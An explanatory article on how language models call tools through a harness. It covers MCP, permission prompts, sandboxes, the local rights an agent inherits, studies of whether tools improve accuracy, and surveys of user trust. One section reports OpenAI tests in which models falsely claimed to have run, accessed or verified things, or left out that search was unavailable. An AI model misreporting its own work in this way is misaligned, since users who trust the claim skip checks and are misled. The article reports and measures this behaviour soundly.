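# Tool use by language models, and whether to let a model run code and open files on your own computer

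## What happens when a language model calls a tool?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training on a large amount of writing sets the model's weights, a long list of numbers inside it. Without outside help, the model answers using only those weights and what the user has typed, so it cannot check today's train times or open a file. It adds up a column of figures by predicting which digits come next.

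Tool use, also called tool calling or function calling, is the usual way around these limits. A tool is a program, such as a search engine, a file reader or a command line, that other software runs at a language model's request. The model writes the request in an agreed format, and the software returns the program's output to the model as more text. Chat assistants use tools to search the web, and coding assistants use them to edit files and run tests, often on the user's own computer.

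That last arrangement makes people uneasy, with some reason. A command line that lets a model total a folder of receipts also lets it delete the folder, and the laptop may hold tax returns and saved passwords. The risk depends partly on which steps the model itself carries out when it "runs" something.

### The loop

A language model calls a tool by writing structured text that names the tool and gives its inputs. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the call and returns the result. The model itself never touches a file or a network connection. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." An agent is a model and a harness together, running in a loop of tool calls until a task is complete.

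Along with the user's question, the harness sends the model a definition of each available tool, which includes a name, a plain-language description and a schema, a formal list of the inputs and their types. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, says that the company's servers insert these definitions into the system message, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation, using a syntax the model was trained on. The definitions take up room in the context, the text a model can take into account at one time, and developers pay for them as they do for any other input. OpenAI also finds that models choose tools more accurately from a short list, and suggests, as a rough guide, offering fewer than twenty at the start of a turn.

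A tool's description matters because the model never receives the code behind the tool. It relies on the description and, later, the result. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls a very detailed description by far the most important factor in tool performance and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool.

Next the model responds with an ordinary answer or a tool call. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that, under the default setting, Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the context. It responds directly when asked for facts that rarely change or for creative writing. Developers can make Claude call tools more or less often by adding a line to their instructions.

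The model generates a call the way it generates a sentence, one fragment at a time. This is easy to see in an older format that Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents, in which the model wrote the call as a block of tagged text and stopped. The harness then passed the result back in a second tagged block, and the model continued from there. Current interfaces give the harness the call as a data object with an identifier, so that it can match each result to its call. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that forces the call to fit the schema, but a call that names the wrong file in the right format still goes through.

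Before running anything, the harness can check the call against rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. An ask rule produces a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic notes in its permissions reference that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. Written instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the harness allows.

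If the call passes, the harness starts the program and collects what it prints. In Claude Code, each shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) runs in its own process, and by default the harness waits two minutes before moving a slow command to the background. According to Anthropic's list of built-in tools, the harness also reads back at most 30,000 characters of a command's output by default, so the model may see only an excerpt of a long log.

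The harness then sends the model a new request, which in the basic version contains the entire conversation so far: the question, the model's call and the tool's result. The harness has to send it all again because the model retains nothing between requests. If the model responds with another call, the loop repeats. If it responds with an answer, the harness shows the answer to the user and stops.

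### Three train receipts

Suppose someone comes back from a work trip with three train receipts saved as text files in one folder. They start an agent in that folder and ask what the receipts add up to. The folder is now the agent's workspace, the folder in which the user has asked the agent to work. The harness offers three tools, `list_files`, `read_file` and `run_command`. A short definition of the second, in the format that Anthropic's interface uses, would look like this:

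```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Return the text of one file in the workspace. Does not change the file.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Name of the file, e.g. notes.txt"
      }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The user has not named the files, so the model first outputs a call to list them. The dot is the usual shorthand for "the current folder".

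```json
{"name": "list_files", "input": {"path": "."}}
```

The harness returns three names, `receipt-1.txt`, `receipt-2.txt` and `receipt-3.txt`. A model can put several calls into one response, and here it asks for all three files together:

```json
{"name": "read_file", "input": {"path": "receipt-1.txt"}}
{"name": "read_file", "input": {"path": "receipt-2.txt"}}
{"name": "read_file", "input": {"path": "receipt-3.txt"}}
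```

Back come the texts. A train receipt has plenty of numbers on it (date, seat, tax, booking reference), and finding the one that the passenger actually paid is a reading task, which the model handles itself. The amounts are 84.50, 129.00 and 46.75 euros. For the addition it writes a one-line script in the programming language Python and asks the harness to run it:

```json
{"name": "run_command",
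 "input": {"command": "python3 -c 'print(84.50 + 129.00 + 46.75)'"}}
```

Python prints 260.25. The harness passes this back to the model with an exit code of 0, which by convention means the program finished without an error. The model writes that the three receipts come to 260.25 euros and makes no further call, so the loop ends.

To answer the user's one question, the harness made four requests to the model and carried out five tool calls. Python did the addition, so the total is right if the three amounts are right. But if a receipt was misread, the script would add the wrong amount and the answer would sound just as confident.

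The settings determine what the user would have seen along the way. According to Anthropic's table of tool types, Claude Code needs approval to run shell commands or change files, but not to read files. In Manual mode, the listing and the three reads would therefore go ahead without a permission prompt, while the Python command would bring one up. Recent versions default to a different mode, in which a classifier (an automated filter) reviews most actions instead of the user.

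Tool calls also affect privacy. If the model runs on a provider's servers, as large commercial models normally do, the third request sends the full text of the receipts off the computer. Reading a file "locally" means that a local program opens it, but the contents are still sent to wherever the model runs.

Real tasks involve more steps. *Coding agent fundamentals*, slides for an autumn 2026 course at UT Austin, shows how a two-line request to fix a search bug can start six commands, including a text search and several rounds of tests. The same slides report an experiment by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. LangChain kept the model fixed and changed only the harness, and the agent's score on a set of 89 command-line tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest single gain came from making the agent run a check on its work before finishing, instead of just rereading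 its code. An agent's results therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

### How models came to write tool calls

In the earliest of these systems, retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a search component fetched relevant passages and the model used them to write its answer. The model had no control over the search. In 2021, OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, on human demonstrations so that it could issue its own search and click commands in a text-only browser. In 2022, the ReAct method showed that prompting alone could produce similar behaviour. The model wrote a line of reasoning, then an action, then read the result before writing the next line, in a loop much like the one agents run today.

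Toolformer, from researchers at Meta in early 2023, made tool use part of the model's training. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict. *SoK*, a survey of reusable skills for agents by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), cites Toolformer as evidence that models can learn to call tools on their own, but notes that this behaviour was mostly limited to single calls.

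In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its commercial interface, and other vendors released their own versions. Before that, a developer who wanted a model to trigger a program generally had to prompt it to produce a set phrase and write code to find that phrase in the reply. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes engineering effort since 2022 as moving outward from the weights to the prompt and then to the harness. That seems a fair description of where the effort went, though it can give the impression that the models themselves did not change.

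Vendors now train models directly for tool use. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories (complete records of tasks, including tool calls and their results) that use the exact definitions of its standard tools for running shell commands and editing files. It claims that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it would with a custom tool that did the same thing. Anthropic gives no figure for the difference and does not explain how it selects the trajectories. Models can also use tools that never appeared in training, like the `read_file` above, because the general format is familiar and the tool's description provides the details.

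Connecting tools was also a nuisance, because every pairing of an application with a data source needed its own connector. To address this, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting harnesses to tools, on 25 November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). An MCP server is the program that offers the tools. The release included ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, among others. If the three receipts were in Google Drive, the user could connect a Drive server in place of `read_file`, and the rest of the example would run much as before.

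An MCP server can run on the user's own computer, although the word "server" misleads people by suggesting a machine somewhere else. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that, in the first working version, Anthropic's desktop app started the servers as processes on the user's computer and exchanged messages with them there. Anthropic's competitors have since adopted the standard. By March 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined Anthropic in a group that is working out how MCP tools should label their own behaviour.

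### What a tool can change, and where it runs

Those labels distinguish tools that only read, such as `list_files` and `read_file`, from tools that change things, such as by writing a file, sending an email or deleting a record. The difference matters to the user because a mistaken read wastes some time and may bring private text into the model's context, but a mistaken deletion can be permanent.

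The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains the four labels that a server can attach to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with the world outside its own system. A missing label defaults to the riskiest value, so an unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. The labels are only advisory. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so under the standard, harnesses should distrust the labels of any server they have no other reason to trust.

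A single label for a whole command-line tool is nearly useless, because the tool's effect depends on the command it is given. In the example, `run_command` added three numbers, but a different command would have erased them. A harness therefore has to check each command. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands it treats as read-only, including `ls`, which lists files, and `cat`, which prints them, and it runs these without a prompt. The command `find` searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it also removes the files it finds, so Anthropic makes an exception for that form. Python is not among the commands Anthropic names as read-only, and it would be hard to justify including it, since a Python script can do almost anything.

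What a tool does doesn't determine where it runs. Anthropic runs some tools on its own machines, including web search and code execution. The loop then runs inside Anthropic's systems, possibly through several searches, before the developer's application receives anything. The developer's application runs other tools, and with a local agent that application is on the user's computer. Anthropic can also define a tool without running it. For example, it publishes the definition of a tool for shell commands, but each developer's harness executes it.

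*Sandbox*, a guide from Cloudflare, a company that rents out computing capacity, describes an agent with a tool that is also called `run_command`. The commands run in Cloudflare's network on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Internet access is off by default, and in the guide's example each command has 60 seconds to finish. The model's call would look the same as the one in the receipts example, but a user who uploads three receipts to a service like this exposes only those files, because a faulty script there cannot reach the user's laptop.

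### The rights a local tool inherits

Desktop operating systems grant rights mainly by user account. A program normally runs with the rights of the person who started it, and so does any program that it starts. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls what each program may read, write and connect to. These controls depend largely on the account, and not on the reason for opening a file. A program usually can't reach system files or other people's accounts without an administrator's password, but it faces few restrictions within the user's own account. Phones differ in giving each app a separate storage area, and current versions of macOS ask before a program first opens certain personal folders.

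In the receipts example, the user starts the harness, the harness starts Python, and Python can then open nearly anything the user could open. That might include twenty years of documents, the files where a browser keeps its logins, and credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that give whoever holds them access to an account or service. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

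The workspace is a boundary only for some tools. Claude Code's file-reading tools, for example, prompt the user before they open a path outside it. But the harness makes that check when it receives the call. Suppose the model had written a longer script to find the receipts by itself, and the script mistakenly searched the user's whole home folder for anything with "receipt" in its name. The harness would receive a Python command and might ask the user to approve it. Once the user agreed, the script could open those files without another check from the harness, and the kernel would allow it. Stopping the script at that stage takes a sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and other resources a program can reach. The same is true of a local MCP server, which also runs as a program under the user's account, however its tools are described.

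Many people now work this way. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best-known local agents in late 2026, and the UT Austin course draws its examples from both. Code editors such as Cursor have agents built in. Most of these products began as aids for programmers, but a command line can be used for many kinds of work, and Anthropic now recommends Claude Code for writing documents, searching files and researching topics. Someone who installs it to sort out travel expenses gives it the same access to the machine as a software engineer does.

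## Do tools make a model's answers more reliable?

The main reason to give a language model tools is to get more correct answers. Search supplies facts that are too recent or too obscure for the model to have learned in training. Code gives exact results for calculations the model would otherwise estimate. The model can also check a claim about a program by running a test, or a claim about a file by opening it.

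Researchers mostly find that tools help, but how much they help depends on the task and the model, and some scores go down. The most useful evidence comes from testing the same model on the same questions with and without tools.

### Looking things up

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so they contain nothing about last week's election. Obscure facts cause a similar problem. If a minor composer's birthplace appeared only once or twice in the training text, the model may well name a plausible but wrong town. Researchers call this kind of false statement a hallucination.

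OpenAI measured how much search helps GPT-5, a model it released in August 2025, by comparing the model's average hallucination rate with browsing enabled and disabled. The results are in the GPT-5 system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. The prompts came from two public collections. LongFact asks for long factual answers about concepts or particular objects, and FActScore asks for biographies, some of obscure people.

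With browsing off, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering had a hallucination rate of 1.1% on concepts, 1.4% on objects and 3.7% on biographies. With browsing on, the rates fell to 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%. Browsing cut the rate by nearly three quarters on biographies and by about 40% on the other two sets, which is roughly what one would expect if it helps most where the model's recall is weakest.

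These rates are low, but ordinary use produces more errors. A third chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that in real conversations the same model got 4.5% of its claims wrong and made at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses, even with search available. The measurement also has a weakness. For a later model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI describes using a second language model with web access to find the errors, and a grader like that could miss a mistake that also appears on the web.

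GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer documents are less helpful on this question. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 model, reports a score of 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It gives no score for the same model without tools, so the post doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

### Computing and checking

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models performed when they could use a general-purpose computer and when they wrote an answer directly. The models did six kinds of task other than programming: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, questions about long documents, and following detailed instructions. The computer was a container, an isolated environment with its own files, Python and some scientific software.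 The models could type commands, edit files, download whatever else they needed and declare the task finished.

The table gives a selection of their scores, in per cent, including the largest gains and losses.

| Task | Model | Without a computer | With a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-5 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0 | 41.5 |
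| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 46.0 | 32.5 |
| Chemistry | MiniMax-M2 | 54.0 | 68.4 |
| Biomedicine | GPT-5 | 55.8 | 49.0 |
| Instruction following | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Instruction following | MiniMax-M2 | 73.0 | 61.3 |

Six of the seven models did better at mathematics when they could use the computer, and GPT-5's errors fell by more than 80%. Mathematics is the clearest case for letting a model run code, although, as with the train receipts, the result will be wrong if the model enters the wrong numbers.

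Models can follow instructions more reliably when they use code to check their work. One instruction-following task asked for three sentences about medieval history, all with the same number of characters and no word in common. Models handle text in fragments that are often several letters long, so they are bad at counting characters. A model with the computer wrote a script to check its draft and found that the sentences were 90, 95 and 91 characters long and repeated the word "the". It then wrote another script that tried many combinations of sentences and found 363 sets that met both conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on instruction-following tasks rose from 59.3% to 72.0% with the computer. A final check also improved results in the LangChain experiment described earlier.

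A check covers only what it tests. The script that counted characters could not check whether the sentences about medieval history were true. Likewise, a program that passes its tests may still fail on an input nobody tested.

On long documents, scores depended heavily on how the harness supplied the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.5% without a computer. With a computer, it scored 61.8% when the documents were files it could search, but only 11.9% when they were pasted into the prompt. For this model, the files mostly avoided a problem that the computer had introduced. Searching files also reduced how much text one model processed per question, to about an eighth of what it processed when reading everything.

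Cheng and colleagues describe the gains for strong models as consistent across all six domains, which slightly overstates their results. Leaving out Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, scores rose in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and domain and fell in four. GPT-5 lost nearly seven points in biomedicine, and another strong model, Kimi K2, lost five. The researchers note that models took the fewest steps on biomedical questions and suggest that they didn't make full use of the computer, which might explain why scores didn't rise but not why they fell.

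The instructions may partly explain the results. In the runs with a computer, the researchers told the models to compute instead of reasoning in words, and many biomedical questions probably require little computation. Either way, the experiment measured the combined effect of the computer and those instructions. The models also had internet access, so they might have found some answers online. To guard against this, the researchers reworded the problems and read a sample of the runs.

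### No call, or the wrong query

A tool can't help if the model never calls it, and a small model can lack the skill to use tools well until it is trained. Direct counts of how often a capable model skips a call it needed are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from Qwen3-4B, which did worse with the computer than without it in four of the six domains. It took an average of 23.7 steps, against 12.6 for the stronger models, yet calculation, file handling and fetching anything from outside each made up fewer than 3% of those steps. After Cheng and colleagues trained it on tasks inside the container, it needed only 7.0 steps, and its mathematics score with the computer rose from 32.5% to 53.3%.

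Stronger models are more likely to skip a tool call because the answer seems settled. As the previous section explained, Claude by default answers directly when a fact rarely changes. Such facts do sometimes change, and a model that answers from memory cannot detect the change.

A model's search can also miss relevant information. In one of the long-document tasks, the model searched for the word "infringement" and read the lines around each match. That worked, but the search would have missed a paragraph that discussed "penalties" without using the word "infringement". The benchmark BrowseComp measures how well models find facts on the web that were chosen to be hard to locate. OpenAI reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed on about one question in twelve. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of effort, so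 a user on a faster setting may get worse results.

### Bad sources and misread ones

Search results include unreliable pages, and a model may treat them as it treats any others. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation also known as RSF, found that chatbots were passing on material from sanctioned Russian state media, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). (A page can also contain text that someone wrote to take control of the model, a separate problem that a later section covers.)

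Ordinary web search also has this weakness, possibly to a greater degree. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. These findings are compatible with those of Reporters Without Borders, because a chatbot can cite a propaganda outlet while saying that its story is false. They suggest that the choice of product matters as much as whether it can search.

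The largest audit of news answers among these studies is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found that 45% had at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead the reader. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

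Gemini raises the overall figure, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The rate also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which was still changing.

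The companion volume, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), collects examples of errors. In an answer to a Finnish broadcaster, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died and the page it cited named his successor, Leo XIV. In an answer to the BBC, it gave the number of bird flu cases in the UK and Europe as seven, which was the number for the UK alone. In both cases the search worked, but the model made an error when it turned the source into an answer. Copilot's error came from an outdated source. It accurately repeated a 2023 article's statement that Sweden had not yet joined NATO, but Sweden had joined in 2024.

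The audit has several limits. The broadcasters asked each assistant to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which most people don't do, and they compete with AI assistants for readers. The assistants have also changed since mid-2025, and they were already improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen to 37%, from 51% in its earlier study. But *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication, presented in January 2026, that found similar problems.

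The audit also did not test the assistants without search. It shows how often assistants that can search get the news wrong, but it does not show that search made them worse. Without search, a model in June 2025 could have answered few questions about an earthquake in March.

### Citations that don't support the sentence

When a model puts a link beside a sentence, the linked page often doesn't support the sentence, even when the sentence is true, so readers can't count on the link to check the claim.

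*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a reliability test of AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Oumi sells software for building AI models and has developed one that detects unsupported claims, so it had an interest in finding some. Oumi took questions from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions with known answers, and saved Google's summaries and the passages they cited. One language model then judged whether each summary answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited passages supported each claim.

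About 91% of 1,609 summaries contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their citations. The citations supported about two thirds of individual claims. Oumi checked every claim in a summary, not just the answer to the question, so a single unsupported detail could make a summary fail.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb also concedes that Google may give its model more text than the passages it cites. The model's answers might then be well supported by text the reader can't see, though that wouldn't help a reader who follows the link. Staff at Oumi checked only a small sample of the automated judgements by hand. For the model that judged whether the cited sources supported a summary, they checked 25 accurate summaries.

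Oumi repeated the test on 158 questions after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of answers that were correct but had at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Accuracy and support can therefore move in opposite directions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but Webb's figures add up only if they are shares of all the answers.

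Chatbots sometimes give links that don't work. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's five main Quebec news stories, with the address of an article for each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, he collected 839 addresses, of which 311 led to an actual article. Another 239 were incomplete and 140 didn't work. Only 142 of the 311 articles matched the chatbot's summary. This was one person's test in one region, though counting broken links takes little expertise.

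### Tools that never ran

A model may also generate a false statement that it has searched, tested or checked something. This can do more damage than an ordinary mistake, because the user may skip a check they believe the model has already done. The final answer is generated text, so it can include "I ran the tests and they all passed" even if the model made no tool call.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether models misreport their work. The first used programming tasks on which models tend to do this, including by falsely claiming to have completed an action, had access to a tool or verified something. GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as Astra. In the second, simpler test, OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable, and recorded how often the final answer failed to mention this. Sol left it out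 ten times as often as Astra. The rates in normal use should be lower, because OpenAI chose the programming tasks to provoke misreporting and ran both tests without the standing instructions that discourage it in its products.

The ratios show an improvement, but not how often the problem still occurs. The launch post gives percentages for what seems to be a related test, an internal hallucination benchmark on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. OpenAI says little about how the benchmark works. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

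False reports of tool use are easy to catch in principle, because the harness carries out every call and can keep a record of them. If a model claims to have run a test but the record shows no test run, the claim is false. Agents such as Claude Code display their calls as they make them, so the user can check the model's claims, which isn't possible in a chat window that shows only the finished answer.

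### How the steps combine

An answer based on a search comes out right only if every step works. Suppose that a model calls the search tool in 95% of the cases where it needs to. When it does, it finds the right source 90% of the time. That source is correct 95% of the time, and the model then reports it correctly 97% of the time. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.79

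These numbers are invented for illustration. Each one is conditional on the step before it, so the 90% refers only to cases in which the model made a call. At these rates, four steps that each look dependable can produce a wrong or unsupported answer about one time in five. If a question needs three separate lookups that succeed or fail independently, all three will work about 49% of the time.

By the same calculation, finding the right source 97% of the time instead of 90% would raise the total from 79% to 85%, while perfect reporting in the last step would raise it only to 81%.

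This estimate leaves out correct answers from memory. If the model skipped the search in 5% of cases but knew the answer in 60% of those, the share of correct answers would rise by three points, to about 82%. The model might still answer correctly from memory after most failures on well-known facts, but after hardly any on yesterday's news. The estimate also assumes that nobody catches an error along the way. An agent can compare a second source or rerun a calculation, and a user can open the link, though few users seem to do so. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

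### What a user gives up by refusing tools

Someone who refuses all tools loses access to current information and considerable accuracy on calculations and obscure facts. On the mathematics problems above, GPT-5 got about one in eight wrong without a computer and one in fifty with one. The loss is small for explanations of familiar concepts, where GPT-5's error rate was 1.1% without search and 0.7% with it. Tasks such as rewording a letter may not need tools.

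Very little of this depends on access to the user's machine. Web search and code can both run on a provider's servers. Cheng and colleagues got their results in containers that held nothing from the user except the task. The traveller with three train receipts could upload them to such a service and get the same total.

Local access is useful when the material is hard to upload or the result has to end up on the user's computer. An agent on the laptop can look for misplaced receipts, search twenty years of documents, or rename a thousand photographs in place. A programmer's tests may need software and settings that exist only on that machine. The programmer can sometimes copy the project to a remote computer instead, but that takes some setup.

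## Why do users hesitate to let a model act on their own computer?

An agent on a laptop can work on files that are hard to upload, but it can usually reach everything else in the user's account too. Users who hesitate to grant that access may worry that the agent will read private files or send them to the provider, change or destroy files, or use their credentials. They may also doubt that they can follow what it does, or wonder who would be responsible for any damage.

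These worries need different remedies, though people often lump them together as a lack of trust. For example, a backup can restore a deleted file but can't retrieve a copy that has already been sent to another machine.

### What each worry would cost the traveller

When the agent reads the three train receipts, their text normally goes to the provider. A receipt typically shows a route, a date and a price, perhaps with a name and the last digits of a bank card. Most travellers could accept this, since the railway and the employer will see the same details anyway. But a script that searched the whole home folder, like the one imagined earlier, might also send the provider a receipt from a pharmacy or a clinic. The user can delete the conversation afterwards, but what happens to the provider's copy depends on the provider.

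If the agent overwrites the three files, the traveller loses the evidence for a claim of 260.25 euros. The railway can probably reissue the receipts, and a bank statement will show the payments, so the mistake might cause only an hour of annoyance. But a command that affects the parent folder could destroy the only copy of a file that no company can reissue.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to collect train receipts on their laptop. The task doesn't require a password, but the browser on the same user account may still be logged in to the railway's website. An agent that looked there for a missing receipt could also cancel a booking, and the traveller would lose the price of the ticket. Restoring the laptop's files wouldn't bring the booking back, because it was cancelled on the railway's computers.

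The agent's work is easy to follow when the command is `print(84.50 + 129.00 + 46.75)`. But a script that opened the files, searched them for amounts and added them up might be twenty lines long. A traveller who doesn't program would have to approve it without understanding it or give up on the task. The harm could be as small as a wrong total. If the model read 129.00 as 192.00, the claim would come to 323.25 euros, 63 euros too much.

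The employer would ask the traveller about those 63 euros, since the traveller signed the claim. Responsibility for lost files is less clear. The user started the agent and perhaps approved the command, the model wrote it, and the harness ran it. Different companies may have made the model and the harness. Software terms commonly limit what a vendor owes for lost data, although consumer law in some countries restricts such clauses. Someone who loses family photographs this way probably shouldn't count on compensation.

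Losing the receipts would do little harm in any of these examples. The more serious outcomes involve files and accounts unrelated to the task, so a user who hesitates is mostly worrying about what else is on the computer.

### What people say in surveys

In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 28,930 people said how far they agreed with six statements about AI agents. Of these, 87% agreed with "I am concerned about the accuracy of the information provided by AI agents" (57% strongly and 30% somewhat), and 81% agreed with "I have concerns about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents" (56% strongly and 25% somewhat).

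Those are large majorities, but the statements are easy to agree with. Neither mentions files, commands or the respondent's own computer. A programmer worried about either sending an employer's code to a provider or having a disk deleted would agree with the second one. In addition, 28% agreed that their company's rules did not allow them to use agents at all, so some people who don't use them aren't making a personal choice.

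Another survey question listed parts of a programmer's work and asked where respondents used AI or planned to. Among those who ruled it out for at least one part, 76% ruled it out for deployment and monitoring, which means putting software into service and keeping it running. Only 29% ruled it out for writing code. Respondents seem to care a good deal that a mistake in a running system reaches customers at once, while there is time to notice a mistake in a draft.

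Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a smaller survey that the company ran in late April 2026, with 1,100 developers and other working professionals. The share using agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% in the 2025 survey. The share who strongly agreed that they had concerns about security had fallen from 56% to 44%, and about accuracy from 57% to 47%. But 60% said they blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

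The evidence that concern fell is weak, though the fall may be real. The second sample was far smaller and may have drawn different people. The article's breakdown by job title is also hard to reconcile with its headline, since no more than 30% of any of the five groups it lists "definitely" agreed that they had security or privacy concerns. The article describes security as a barrier to adoption, but the 2025 statement was only about having concerns.

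Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, while only 6.6% said they would trust it for important decisions. The importance of easy verification suggests why it is harder to trust a model with a command line than with a draft email. A user can check the email before sending it, but many users can't tell what a shell command will do by reading it, and its effects may be permanent by the time they see them.

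None of these samples represents programmers in general, let alone everyone who owns a laptop. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and that respondents choose to take part. The survey's question about AI use also changed from "AI tools" to "AI tools or AI agents" in 2026, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable.

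The Pew Research Center surveyed US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 for *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026). It found that 71% thought wider use of AI would put their personal data at greater risk. Only 3% thought their data would become safer, 10% saw little difference and 16% weren't sure. The question was about AI in general, so respondents might have been thinking of scam calls, face recognition or hospital records.

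People can distrust AI in general and still give it access to their files. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, yet 84% used such tools or planned to. Someone can tell Pew that AI threatens their privacy and then let an agent sort their downloads folder because it contains nothing they care about. Conversely, a doctor who admires these systems may refuse to run one on a laptop that holds patients' records. Researchers have to ask about specific data and a specific purpose to learn what people would allow.

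### A study of permission decisions

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and removed two for invalid responses. Each participant spent about 18 minutes training an imaginary personal assistant and was paid $4.20.

The researchers wrote 65 requests that a user might make, such as retrieving last year's tax filing. The requests covered eight areas of life and involved 21 tools, including a calendar, a bank and a cloud drive. Participants first answered questions about their attitude to privacy. Earlier research had found that answering such questions makes people more careful. They then answered five questions about which tools and data the assistant would need, and 20 about permissions.

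For each piece of data in the permission questions, participants could always share it, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it. In five of the 20 questions, the requested data included something the assistant did not need. Every permission question carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

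Answers depended heavily on the subject. Participants chose "always" in 56% of cases about entertainment but only 22% of cases about finance, and "never" in 3% and 17% respectively. The tool also mattered, as this selection shows (in per cent of answers).

| Tool and area | Always | Yes, ask next time | No, ask next time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Music, entertainment | 68.3 | 30.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
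| Calendar, work | 43.8 | 47.4 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Cloud drive, work | 22.6 | 64.5 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Cloud drive, travel | 17.8 | 56.3 | 9.6 | 16.4 |
| Banking, finance | 24.8 | 50.6 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| Tax management, finance | 22.6 | 50.2 | 9.2 | 18.0 |

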